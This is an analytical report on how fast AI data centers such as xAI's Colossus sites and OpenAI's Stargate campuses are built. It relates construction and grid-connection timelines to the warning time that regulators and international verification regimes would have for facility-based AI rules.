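# Fast AI data center construction and the warning time it leaves for rules

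## Why rules for AI data centers depend on construction time

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and in the United States their builders usually have to wait for that electricity. JLL, a real-estate services firm that tracks the sector, put the average wait for a grid connection at four years in its *North America Data Center Report* (2025). Yet the AI company xAI reportedly built Colossus 1, its first large cluster of AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Others had told xAI to expect two years, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research institute Epoch AI.

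Some existing and proposed AI rules apply to the data center itself. For example, an operator may have to register a site above a certain size or admit inspectors. Facility-based rules like these give an authority something physical to find and measure, but the authority has to find it in time.

### What the buildings contain

AI data centers draw an unusual amount of power for their size. Epoch AI describes a standard Nvidia cabinet, or "rack", that holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The rack is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

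Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it outdoors through chillers and, at some sites, cooling towers. This equipment is large and has to be outdoors, so Epoch AI considers the sites hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as Seattle and takes a few thousand workers around two years to build.

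### The stages of a conventional build

*The Rise of Data Centers*, a JLL slide deck (Farney, 2025), describes the usual sequence for a conventional project. The developer first negotiates a letter of intent and then a purchase agreement for the land. Over the next 12 to 18 months, it checks the site, seeks zoning approval, and completes a power study and design in parallel. The next stage, which Farney calls power development, covers site preparation, line extensions and the delivery of power equipment with long order times. He estimates that this stage takes three to seven years.

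Farney's stages would take from four and a quarter to almost nine years if done one after another. The lower figure is probably too low, because he allows at least four years for the power equipment alone.

Construction can continue while the building waits for power. Crews first put up the shell, the building without power equipment, cooling or computers. They then install the electrical and cooling systems and test them, with the testing known as commissioning. The tenant is usually responsible for the chips. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) gives 18 months as the worldwide average for building a 50-megawatt (MW) data center, without a separate figure for chips or testing. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* also gives 18 months, measured from groundbreaking until the building receives power, and warns that a shortage of commissioning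 specialists can add months. The trade writer Lovely (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*

| Stage | Usual duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent and purchase agreement | 3 to 4 months | Farney |
| Checks on the site (due diligence) | 4 months or more | Farney |
| Zoning approval | 6 to 12 months | Farney |
| Power study and design | 12 to 18 months | Farney |
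| Site preparation | 6 months | Farney |
| Shell | 18 to 24 months | Lovely |
| Delivery of electrical and cooling equipment | 42 weeks on average in the US | JLL |
| Complete 50 MW build | about 18 months | JLL |
| Utility line extensions | 12 to 24 months | Farney |
| Grid connection, from request to delivery | about 4 years on average in the US | JLL |

Many of these stages overlap, so a project takes less time than the sum of the stages in the table. Its earliest possible finish depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps. If the building takes two years and the grid connection takes four, constructing the building faster won't finish the project sooner. Lovely warns contractors about ending up with a finished building but no agreement for power.

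Equipment deliveries can also determine how long construction takes. JLL's 42-week average lead time covers everything from switchgear to chillers and is 83 percent above the 2019 level. According to Lovely, most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers. Developers respond by ordering some materials as much as 24 months ahead and keeping 6 to 12 months of critical parts in stock, but 57 percent of projects still ran at least three months late in 2025, according to JLL.

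### Where the two usual figures come from

People who discuss these projects often quote 18 to 24 months for the shell alongside four years for the power. Both figures appear in Lovely's August 2026 article, and both are easy to misread.

Lovely gives no source for the 18 to 24 months. *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the same range, but as the time in which a developer can build an entire hyperscale data center, one of the very large sites that cloud companies run. That reading fits the other evidence better, because an average 50 MW project could hardly be complete in 18 months if the bare shell alone took 18 to 24.

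Some other estimates of the full build are shorter and some are longer. The industry association Infrastructure Masons says in iMasons' *State of the Digital Infrastructure Industry* (2026) that project timelines are falling from 24–36 months to 12–18 months. Sightline Climate, a data firm cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), also uses 12–18 months. Boston Consulting Group, as quoted by the University of Florida, allows two to three years for a data center on undeveloped land.

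Satellite data suggest that construction times are toward the shorter end of the range. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due to open in 2025, using weekly images from land clearing to completion. The median build took five months less than older planning models assume, and large campuses were built at least as fast as smaller ones. SynMax sells this monitoring, and its median doesn't show how long the fastest and slowest builds took. But its figures are based on observations of real sites, and most of the other figures don't appear to be.

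The four-year figure has a clearer origin. Lovely calls it a national average and credits JLL's *Outlook*, but JLL claims there that the wait exceeds four years in "primary data center markets", and the chart beside that claim covers cities from Amsterdam to Mumbai. The American average comes from JLL's earlier North America report. The distinction matters because the *Outlook* chart is for new 50 MW data centers, and the largest AI sites need ten or twenty times as much power.

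Larger requests for power seem to take longer. Lovely gives seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Farney told an industry conference that "Power takes 10 years if you want 500 megawatts", as reported in Data Center Frontier's *ISE Expo 2026* (2026), though this was a spoken remark, not a measurement. Estimates also vary for reasons other than size. Area Development cites the real-estate firm CBRE's estimate of two to four years in core US markets, while Boston Consulting Group estimates four to eight. Four years is best treated as a rough midpoint for ordinary projects. Lovely puts the wait at only 12 to 18 months as recently as 2022.

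The industry calls the wait between requesting electricity and receiving it at the site "time to power." It includes the utility's studies, planning and purchasing, as well as regulatory approvals and the construction of lines and substations. If the high-voltage network needs an upgrade, the Belfer Center expects planning, approval and construction to take 7 to 10 years.

### Measuring time and size

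Regulators care about the warning window, which runs from the first sign that an outside authority could act on to the day the facility runs at the size the rule covers. It is easy to confuse with lead time, which matters to builders and runs from the first site work to first operation, the first day AI chips at the site run on live power.

A data center's size can mean its IT power, its facility power or its computing capacity. IT power is the electric power available to the computers alone, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, which usually add another 20 to 50 percent. Computing capacity depends on the chips as well as the power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Analysts therefore often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

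A hypothetical site with 1,000 racks of 72 chips, each rack drawing 100 kilowatts, would have an IT power of 100 MW and a facility power of 120 to 150 MW. A rule with a 110 MW threshold would cover the site if the threshold applied to facility power, but not if it applied to IT power. If each of the 72,000 chips had 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, the site would have 180,000 H100-equivalents.

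If crews clear the land on January 1, 2027, and the first chips run on July 1, 2028, the lead time is 18 months. The site would reach its full 100 MW three months later, on October 1, 2028. If the rule applies from 100 MW of IT power, the warning window ends on that date. An authority that reads building applications would have 24 months of warning if the operator filed one on October 1, 2026, while an authority that learns of the site from a satellite image in July 2027 would have 15 months.

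### Construction time as an anchor for rules

The argument for facility-based rules starts from the fact that AI models can change faster than an authority can respond. A company can replace a model within months, while an authority needs time to notice an activity, find out what it is and decide what to do. Large buildings and their power supplies take years to build, so an authority can more easily keep up if its rules apply to them.

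Construction time gives regulators warning only if advanced AI depends on large sites. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so on that trend the largest training run two years later would need some 2.5 million. Epoch AI's best guess is that companies will keep training each model in a single data center over that period, because the sites are growing fast enough, though it calls this far from clear. If it is right, anyone who wants to train a leading model must first build a very large data center, and an authority that monitors construction will learn about the capacity before anyone can use it.

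In this argument, most of the warning time comes from the power supply. A developer who wants grid power has to tell a utility, years ahead, how many megawatts it needs and where. Without that request, the warning time is only the construction period, which on the figures above is closer to one or two years than to four.

An authority could use the time in at least three ways. The simplest is registration, in which the operator declares the site, its owner and its planned capacity before the first chips run. The authority needs enough notice to spot a large undeclared project and demand a declaration.

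It could also inspect the site during construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple form of inspection in which international inspectors visit existing data centers, count the chips and install security cameras so that declared chips cannot be removed unnoticed. At a site still under construction, inspectors could agree on access and install the cameras before the chips arrive, which should be easier than getting into a data center already in operation.

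The hardest use of warning time is responding to a violation before the violator benefits from it. Suppose several countries agree to limit the size of AI data centers and one of them secretly starts building an oversized site. That country gains nothing from the site until it is running. If the others notice early, they can protest, impose penalties or prepare to build their own before the site is finished, and a government that expects this has less reason to cheat. The warning time has to be long enough to detect the site, check the evidence, reach a political decision and let the response take effect.

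Early signs can be unreliable, though. Developers file what the Belfer Center calls "phantom" requests, asking several utilities for power for a single project. SynMax counted nearly 600 US projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that had announced a 2026 opening, but by April it expected about 200 projects and 10 GW to open that year. An authority that acted on every grid request or press release would spend much of its time on sites that are never built. Waiting until land is cleared would give it better evidence but less warning.

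Scher and Thiergart doubt that buildings are the best thing to watch. They would mainly track chips, starting at the few factories that make them. They think covert data centers may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across several locations, could let many smaller data centers act as one. A violator might then spread the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, well below any threshold meant for giant campuses. This objection applies however long construction takes, and it is strongest when a government is trying to hide what it is doing. A company building openly for commercial reasons has less incentive to accept the extra complications of splitting its training.

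Fast construction is a separate problem that affects both open and secret projects. An operator can skip the wait for the grid by generating its own electricity, and can skip much of the construction by moving into an existing building. If operators can do both at the sizes that rules cover, the warning window could shrink from years to months. It is unclear which of the three uses would still be possible in that time.

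## How xAI built Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI avoided most of the early building work at its Memphis sites by putting Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory and the first part of Colossus 2 in a warehouse. It ran them on gas-fired generators while grid power was scarce or missing, rather than wait for the grid. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, so recent sources name the owner as SpaceX or SpaceXAI. Epoch AI provides the most detailed public dates for both sites, based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

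### Colossus 1: from a new road to 100,000 chips

Work on Colossus 1 began on April 24, 2024, with a new road on the site of the old Electrolux factory, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW of IT power on August 11. By September 2, 131 days after work began, it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 MW.

xAI's own figure is 122 days. Its founder, Elon Musk, wrote on September 2 that the team had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he added. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reproduces the post. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, later used the same number. According to NVIDIA, the 122 days covered both the facility and the computer, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

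Neither company said which event it counted from. Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3, nine days after the road that Epoch AI identified. xAI may have started counting when work began inside the building, which satellite images wouldn't show, but a nine-day gap makes little difference either way.

The choice of end date matters more, because xAI switched the cluster on in stages. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* dates the first switch-on to July 2024. This fits Musk's September announcement if a small part of the cluster ran first. Lead time ends on the first day any chips run, so a July switch-on makes it 68 to 98 days.

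| Count | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days (Musk, Nvidia) | No stated event; about May 3, 2024, counting back | 100,000 H100s "online", about September 2 |
| 131 days (Epoch AI's dates) | New road on the site, April 24 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, September 2 |
| 109 days (Epoch AI's dates) | New road on the site, April 24 | 25,000 H100-equivalents, August 11 |
| 68 to 98 days (Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware) | New road on the site, April 24 | First switch-on, some time in July |
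| 19 days (Nvidia) | First rack on the floor | Start of training |

Nvidia's 19-day figure probably also describes the early, partial stage. If training had started on September 2, the first rack would have arrived on August 14, but Epoch AI reports that the site already had 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11. The figure therefore seems to cover the time from the first racks to a first training run, so it doesn't show that xAI installed 100,000 chips in under three weeks.

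It is also unclear how much of the cluster could run at once in September. Epoch AI dates the full 100,000 chips to the day of Musk's post and uses company statements, so its date doesn't independently confirm his claim. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the facility wasn't fully online, though xAI was already expanding it by then. Tom's Hardware reported that the first phase reached full operating capacity only when a new substation connected it to the grid in 2025. "Online" may have meant that all the chips were installed and usable, but without enough power to run them all at full load.

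xAI says it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days, as reported in Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Ninety-two days from the first announcement, on September 2, would be December 3, 2024. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, 168 days after that announcement, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The dates may differ because xAI started counting after September 2 or stopped when the chips were in place.

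By July 22, 2025, xAI had added a further 30,000 newer chips, bringing Colossus 1 to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate drops to 268 MW for September and October, when xAI was replacing part of the cooling system, and returns to 340 MW in November. The site hasn't grown since. In May 2026, Anthropic, another AI company, agreed to use all of it.

### What the 122 days leave out

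The largest step xAI skipped was constructing a building shell, which Lovely estimates takes 18 to 24 months. It used a factory that Electrolux had built with help from a 2010 state grant of $97 million, according to a public update by the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025). *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article on Memphis infrastructure, gives the floor area as 785,000 square feet and says the plant had been empty since 2020.

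According to the same article, a holding company bought the factory for $35 million in December 2023. If that company was already acting for xAI, the project took eight to nine months from purchase to the September announcement. The article also claims that xAI had been building for six months when the public heard of the project in June 2024. The late-April road work identified by Epoch AI doesn't support that claim, and Hetzner reported that xAI chose Memphis only in June. Hetzner's June date is probably that of the public announcement, since work on the site had started before then.

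The factory also came with utilities. MLGW lists an existing 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main, to which xAI added an 8-inch connection at its own expense. The gas main was especially useful because xAI could burn gas for electricity next to the building. The factory also had grid power, but only 8 MW.

xAI also did not have to wait for some of its chips after choosing the site. Hetzner reported that xAI took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Another buyer with an equally suitable factory might still have waited months for chips.

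Finally, the 122 days ended long before the grid connection was complete. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, approved 150 MW for the site on November 7, 2024 (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). That was 66 days after Musk announced that the cluster was online, and the electricity arrived even later.

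### Did xAI build a substation in 97 days?

A substation steps high-voltage electricity down to a voltage that a site can use. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* claims that xAI built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million, compared with the 12 to 18 months MLGW usually takes. The cost matches DataCenter Dynamics' report that xAI had pledged $24 million for a new 150 MW substation. The 97-day figure appears only in the newsletter article, which cites no document for it.

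Other evidence makes the claim doubtful. According to the article, the first substation was finished in August 2024. But in January 2025, Fortune reported that MLGW had to schedule construction of a substation to supply the first 150 MW, with temporary generators running in the meantime. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* reports that xAI's electricity bills rose in April 2025, when the company appeared to connect fully to the new substation for the first time. An August completion would also mean work began in late May or earlier, well before the July 9 service agreement that the article mentions.

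The article also gives 97 days for the second new substation, and the public record contradicts that claim more directly. MLGW described the substation as under construction on May 5, 2025, and Epoch AI still saw construction in the yard on October 19, so the work took at least 167 days. The substation looked complete and connected in an image from February 2026.

Even if crews did finish the first substation's main structure in 97 days, that figure isn't comparable to the utility's normal 12 to 18 months. The 97 days cover only construction, while the 12 to 18 months start when the utility decides to fund a substation, so they include design and purchasing. A fairer measure runs from the July 2024 service agreement to full connection in April 2025. That is about nine months, which is still faster than the utility's normal schedule.

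xAI had good reason to pay for the work. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the 100,000-chip cluster at $5.3 billion, so $24 million for a substation was less than half a percent of the total.

### How Colossus 1 got its electricity

In summer 2024 the grid could supply only a small part of the power the chips needed. The cluster's 139 MW of IT power corresponds to roughly 170 to 210 MW of facility power. The television station WREG reported that MLGW planned to spend $760,000 to raise the existing substation's capacity from 8 MW to 50 MW by August 1. That would have covered less than a third of the site's peak demand, and in May 2025 MLGW was still supplying 8 MW through that substation.

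xAI made up the difference with gas. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based on satellite images and public documents, dates the arrival of the first mobile generators to June 2024. Aerial photographs later showed as many as 35 gas turbines at the site, more than twice the 15 on its permit. Cleanview also describes the site as powered up "four months" after the generators came, but its own timeline has them arriving in June and the first cluster starting in September, which is about three.

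TVA attached conditions to the 150 MW it approved in November. Its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, told reporters that xAI had committed to installing large batteries and to cutting its demand within 30 minutes of a request, according to LPM (2024). This let TVA serve xAI without having to supply its full load on the hottest and coldest days, when xAI could switch to its own power or slow its computers.

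By May 5, 2025, MLGW could supply the full 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. Before that, MLGW and TVA had studied the effect on the network, xAI had paid for transmission line upgrades, and the TVA board had voted. Colossus 1 went through most of the steps of an ordinary grid connection, but on-site generation let the chips run while those steps were under way.

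Sources disagree on the batteries' power capacity. Tom's Hardware put it at 150 MW in 2025. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, with 324 MW in May 2025, but only 119 Megapacks with about 120 MW a year later. Cleanview's two figures imply quite different power ratings per battery, so the drop may not be real. The batteries can smooth sudden changes in demand or cover a short interruption, but the energy they store has to come from the turbines or the grid.

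xAI asked for a second 150 MW, and MLGW was reviewing the request by January 2025. In May the utility expected to deliver the power by December, provided TVA agreed. *The Factory That Changed Everything* dates TVA's approval to February 12, 2026, the day after Epoch AI's image of the finished substation. Cleanview now credits the site with 300 MW of grid power, plus 198 MW from 12 remaining turbines.

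But it isn't clear that xAI receives 300 MW. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* reported in August 2026 that MLGW supplied less than 160 MW to the two Colossus sites combined. That matches the first 150 MW plus a small supply at Colossus 2. Cleanview inferred the 300 MW from the finished substation, which shows how much power the equipment could carry, so xAI may have the equipment and approval for 300 MW but draw less.

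### Colossus 2: from cleared land to a gigawatt

Colossus 2 is on Tulane Road in Memphis, near the Mississippi border. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* begins on February 28, 2025, when crews were clearing land next to an existing building. Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis begin theirs on March 7, when they say xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet and two neighboring sites.

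Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers outside the building by August 22, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment. They describe this as going from zero to 200 MW in six months. That figure measures cooling capacity, but the chips also need electricity. On September 8, Epoch AI saw several gas turbines that were not yet fully connected at the power plant that was to supply the site.

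Epoch AI dates the first running cluster to October 19, when the turbines looked connected, 233 days after the land clearing. It puts the cluster at about 278,000 H100-equivalents and 239 MW of IT power. SpaceX's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes this first cluster as about 110,000 chips using 210 MW. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the chips' servers, which would explain why its own figure is higher.

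If the October date is right, the cooling was ready almost two months before the chips started running, and the power supply determined when they could start, even without a grid connection. But Ontiveros and colleagues reported that seven 35 MW turbines were already operating in mid-September. If so, some chips could have started up to a month before Epoch AI's date.

*Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) and ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* give a later start date for Colossus 2: January 2026, the month Musk made a disputed claim that it had reached a gigawatt. A January start would make the lead time 10 to 11 months instead of less than eight. Epoch AI's October date fits the company filing and the visible equipment better, but outside observers can't easily tell whether equipment that looks ready is in use.

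The site grew much faster after the first cluster. Epoch AI estimates that IT power was 490 MW on April 6, 2026, after xAI added a second cluster of about 110,000 chips, and 946 MW on June 15, after it added at least 220,000 more. The June estimate is less direct than the earlier ones because the S-1 described that expansion as the next phase. Epoch AI checked it against the equipment on site and found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW but well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

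A second company filing gives some support to Epoch AI's figures. SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" on June 30, 2026, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, an article on an investor site. This measure multiplies the number of installed chips by the power each can draw. Epoch AI's June figures for the two Colossus sites total 1,286 MW, about 8 percent less. The company's figure should be somewhat higher because it includes installed chips that may not be running.

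By June, Colossus 2 had passed a gigawatt of facility power, the measure Epoch AI uses for its one-gigawatt milestone, but not of IT power. Assuming overhead adds 20 to 50 percent to IT power, the site's 490 MW of IT power in April meant 590 to 740 MW of facility power, and its 946 MW in June meant about 1,140 to 1,420 MW.

Colossus 2 thus crossed one gigawatt of facility power between April 6 and June 15, 2026, 402 to 472 days (about 13 to 15.5 months) after the land clearing. Epoch AI had earlier projected 12 months. The date range assumes the IT power estimates are correct, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that about one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. An error that large could move the crossing outside these dates. The company's chip counts make such an error less likely, because Epoch AI considers estimates based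 on chip counts more reliable than those based on cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's late-November data put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, making it the largest AI data center it tracks. By this stricter measure, the site took between 15.5 and 21 months to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's November 6 ranking still listed it at 946 MW, but some of the added capacity may have started before November and been counted late.

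The table combines the dates for both sites. Days are counted from the first site work that Epoch AI records, and facility power is rounded.

| Site and date | Days | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Main power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, April 24, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Existing 8 MW grid supply |
| Colossus 1, August 11, 2024 | 109 | 35 MW | 40–50 MW | 25,000 | Mobile gas generation, some grid |
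| Colossus 1, September 2, 2024 | 131 | 139 MW | 170–210 MW | 100,000 | Mobile gas generation, some grid |
| Colossus 1, February 17, 2025 | 299 | 278 MW | 330–420 MW | 200,000 | Gas turbines, new substation not fully connected |
| Colossus 1, July 22, 2025 | 454 | 340 MW | 410–510 MW | 276,000 | 150 MW from the grid, gas turbines, batteries |
| Colossus 2, February 28, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None for computing |
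| Colossus 2, October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 MW | 290–360 MW | 278,000 | Turbines in Southaven, batteries |
| Colossus 2, April 6, 2026 | 402 | 490 MW | 590–740 MW | 556,000 | Turbines in Southaven, batteries |
| Colossus 2, June 15, 2026 | 472 | 946 MW | 1,140–1,420 MW | 1,112,000 | Turbines in Southaven, batteries |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | about 640 | 1,246 MW | 1,500–1,870 MW | 1,475,000 | Turbines in Southaven, batteries, grid connection around the end of the month |

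xAI brought the first cluster at each site into use at almost the same average pace, a little over 1 MW of IT power per day from the start of site work. Colossus 2 took 102 days longer than Colossus 1, but its first cluster was also 100 MW larger. Between October 2025 and June 2026, however, Colossus 2 added about 3 MW per day. At that rate, a site that already has land, buildings and a working power plant could add another 100 MW in little more than a month.

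### Electricity from across the state line

Colossus 2 had almost no grid power for its first 21 months. MLGW had received an initial request for 260 MW by May 2025 but hadn't studied it, because xAI was still discussing amounts of up to 1.1 GW and hadn't submitted a final request. In a July 22 notice, MLGW (2025) said it supplied about 0.5 MW to the site and wasn't powering the supercomputer. Half a megawatt would run roughly five of the 100-kilowatt racks that fill such a building, before any cooling.

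xAI also could not repeat its Colossus 1 approach, because the Tulane Road building had only a small domestic gas line and so no ready supply for large turbines next to it. Instead, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI generates electricity there and sends it to Memphis over its own medium-voltage lines, with Tesla batteries at the receiving end. Epoch AI suggests that faster approval in Mississippi may also have been a reason for the choice.

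The power plant grew along with the computers. Cleanview's timeline lists 18 temporary turbines in summer 2025 and 27 turbines, with 495 MW of capacity, late that year. xAI installed another 19, with about 500 MW, between March and May 2026. In mid-May, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in satellite images and estimated their total capacity at 1.3 GW. All were temporary, either on trailers or semi-permanent. The 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi regulators had permitted in March were not yet in place.

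These figures fit Epoch AI's estimate that the computers accounted for 946 MW of IT power in June. Epoch AI normally assumes that the sites of companies such as xAI need 1.4 times their IT power at peak, which would be about 1.3 GW here. That would have left almost no spare turbines if the whole site ran at full load. The normal margin was probably wider, because large data centers usually average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Still, when opponents asked a court in May to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

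The battery installation also grew. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a satellite image from July showed 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub.

### The grid connection and further expansion in late 2026

In August 2026, SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, asked TVA to supply power directly to the Colossus 2 campus, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. The TVA board approved a load of more than 100 MW on August 20. SpaceXAI agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers, just as it had paid for the substations at Colossus 1. On November 29, Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power."

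TVA has since confirmed that Colossus 2 is connected. Skidmore and ITHome's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* both report the announcement, in which TVA also mentioned large-scale battery storage on the site. TVA gave no capacity figure, so the gigawatt figure so far comes only from Musk. Skidmore notes that TVA also didn't confirm how much power was available immediately.

The connection came at least 18 months after xAI's initial request, which it had made by May 2025. The board's approval came only a little over three months before the connection, so the time between them is a poor measure of time to power. Colossus 2 began operating in October 2025 and ran on its own power for more than 13 months before it was connected.

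SpaceX plans to keep expanding. A permanent 1.2 GW gas plant is to replace the temporary turbines in Southaven. Skidmore reports that the company agreed in July to remove 69 of those turbines over the following year. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 by late February 2027, when it expects a third building to be complete.

Part of xAI's growth comes from converting more buildings. In January 2026, the Mississippi governor's office announced in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) that xAI had bought a building there and was refitting it, which would bring the company's total computing power to nearly 2 GW. Musk has since added two more Southaven sites, a former police and fire training center and a warehouse that once stored Spam. ServerNews reported that he expected the first to start by the end of November and the second in December, with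 about 420,000 chips between them.

Musk's forecasts are much higher than the outside estimates. In a September post that Heffernan quotes, he listed 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and promised 220,000 more within a week and another 220,000 in November, which would bring the total to 990,000 by the end of that month. Epoch AI's figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 580,000 chips of the types installed there. The two counts may cover different buildings, and some chips may be installed but without power. As of early December, neither SpaceX nor Epoch AI had confirmed that the two newest sites were running.

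## How long Stargate and other gigawatt sites take

xAI took Colossus 2 past one gigawatt of facility power in 13 to 15.5 months, but it had a warehouse and a former power plant to work with. Most sites of this size start on open land. The best-known group of them is Stargate, a $500 billion program in which OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank are building data centers for OpenAI's use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power, not far below New York City's peak demand. Oracle is to own the computers at five of them and SoftBank those at Milam County and Lordstown.

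### Where the Stargate sites stand

Abilene is the only US Stargate site known to be running. The table gives the month of Epoch AI's latest information for each site, because some of it is several months old.

| Site | Site work began | IT power running | Planned facility power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 824 MW (November 2026, estimate) | 1.2 GW | November 2026 |
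| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | None (July 2026) | 2.0 GW | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | None (July 2026) | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | October 2025 | None (June 2026) | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | October 2025 | None (April 2026) | Under 0.3 GW | No date |
| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | None (April 2026) | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
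| Port Washington, Wisconsin | January 2026 | None (April 2026) | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |

Five of the seven sites have completion dates in the last quarter of 2028, and some of those dates are little more than placeholders. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* bases its estimate for the Milam County site on other sites, where the median time from land clearing to one gigawatt is 2 to 2.5 years. At that pace, Milam County would be finished around the beginning of 2028. Epoch AI adds a year because delays are more likely than speedups and the median rests on little evidence. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the site, calls it a "fast-build" project, and regulatory filings had the first building due by October 2026.

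Epoch AI made a similar adjustment for the Doña Ana County campus. A stormwater permit has construction ending at the end of 2027, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion at the end of 2028. STACK Infrastructure (2025) announced on September 26, 2025, that it would develop the campus, and Cleanview dates the start of construction to the same month. Cleanview reported that no vertical construction had begun by April 2026. By June 22, Epoch AI could see structural work on the main buildings, but no finished roofs. The campus is to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, and there is no public plan for a grid connection.

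Shackelford County has the most detailed schedule. The developer, Vantage, plans ten buildings with 140 MW of IT power each and has filed completion dates for them with the state of Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to each date for installing and testing equipment, which puts the expected start of operations at August 2027 for the first building and November 2028 for the tenth. The site should pass one gigawatt of facility power in March or April 2028, about 31 months after land clearing. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but its filing gives February 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the first building will take over 24 months, compared with 16 at Abilene, 20 kilometers away.

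The Michigan and Wisconsin sites are at an earlier stage. Both had foundations under way in early 2026 and will get power from the grid. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, run by SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn. Epoch AI saw some cleared land there but no large data center. OpenAI had announced that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but that now looks unlikely.

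OpenAI announced five of these sites together in September 2025. One had no named location beyond "the Midwest", according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. In Shackelford County, crews had started clearing land almost two months before the announcement.

Stargate also has a site in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 owns the computers. Epoch AI's first entry for the site, dated June 9, 2025, lists no computing capacity. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100-equivalents for December 1, 2026, and 2 million for January 2028. If the first entry marks the start of site work, the first stage would take about 18 months and the full project about 31. Those times are close to Abilene's, so the Emirati site is not yet evidence that building abroad is much faster.

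### Abilene, building by building

Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, is building the Abilene campus as eight similar buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. Crews began clearing land for the first two on May 31, 2024. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The facility power figures are IT power multiplied by the ratio of the site's planned 1.2 GW to its 824 MW of IT power.

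| Buildings running | Date | Days since land clearing | IT power | Facility power | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | 103 MW | 150 MW | Satellite image, Crusoe announcement |
| 1–2 | December 24, 2025 | 572 | 206 MW | 300 MW | State filing, satellite images |
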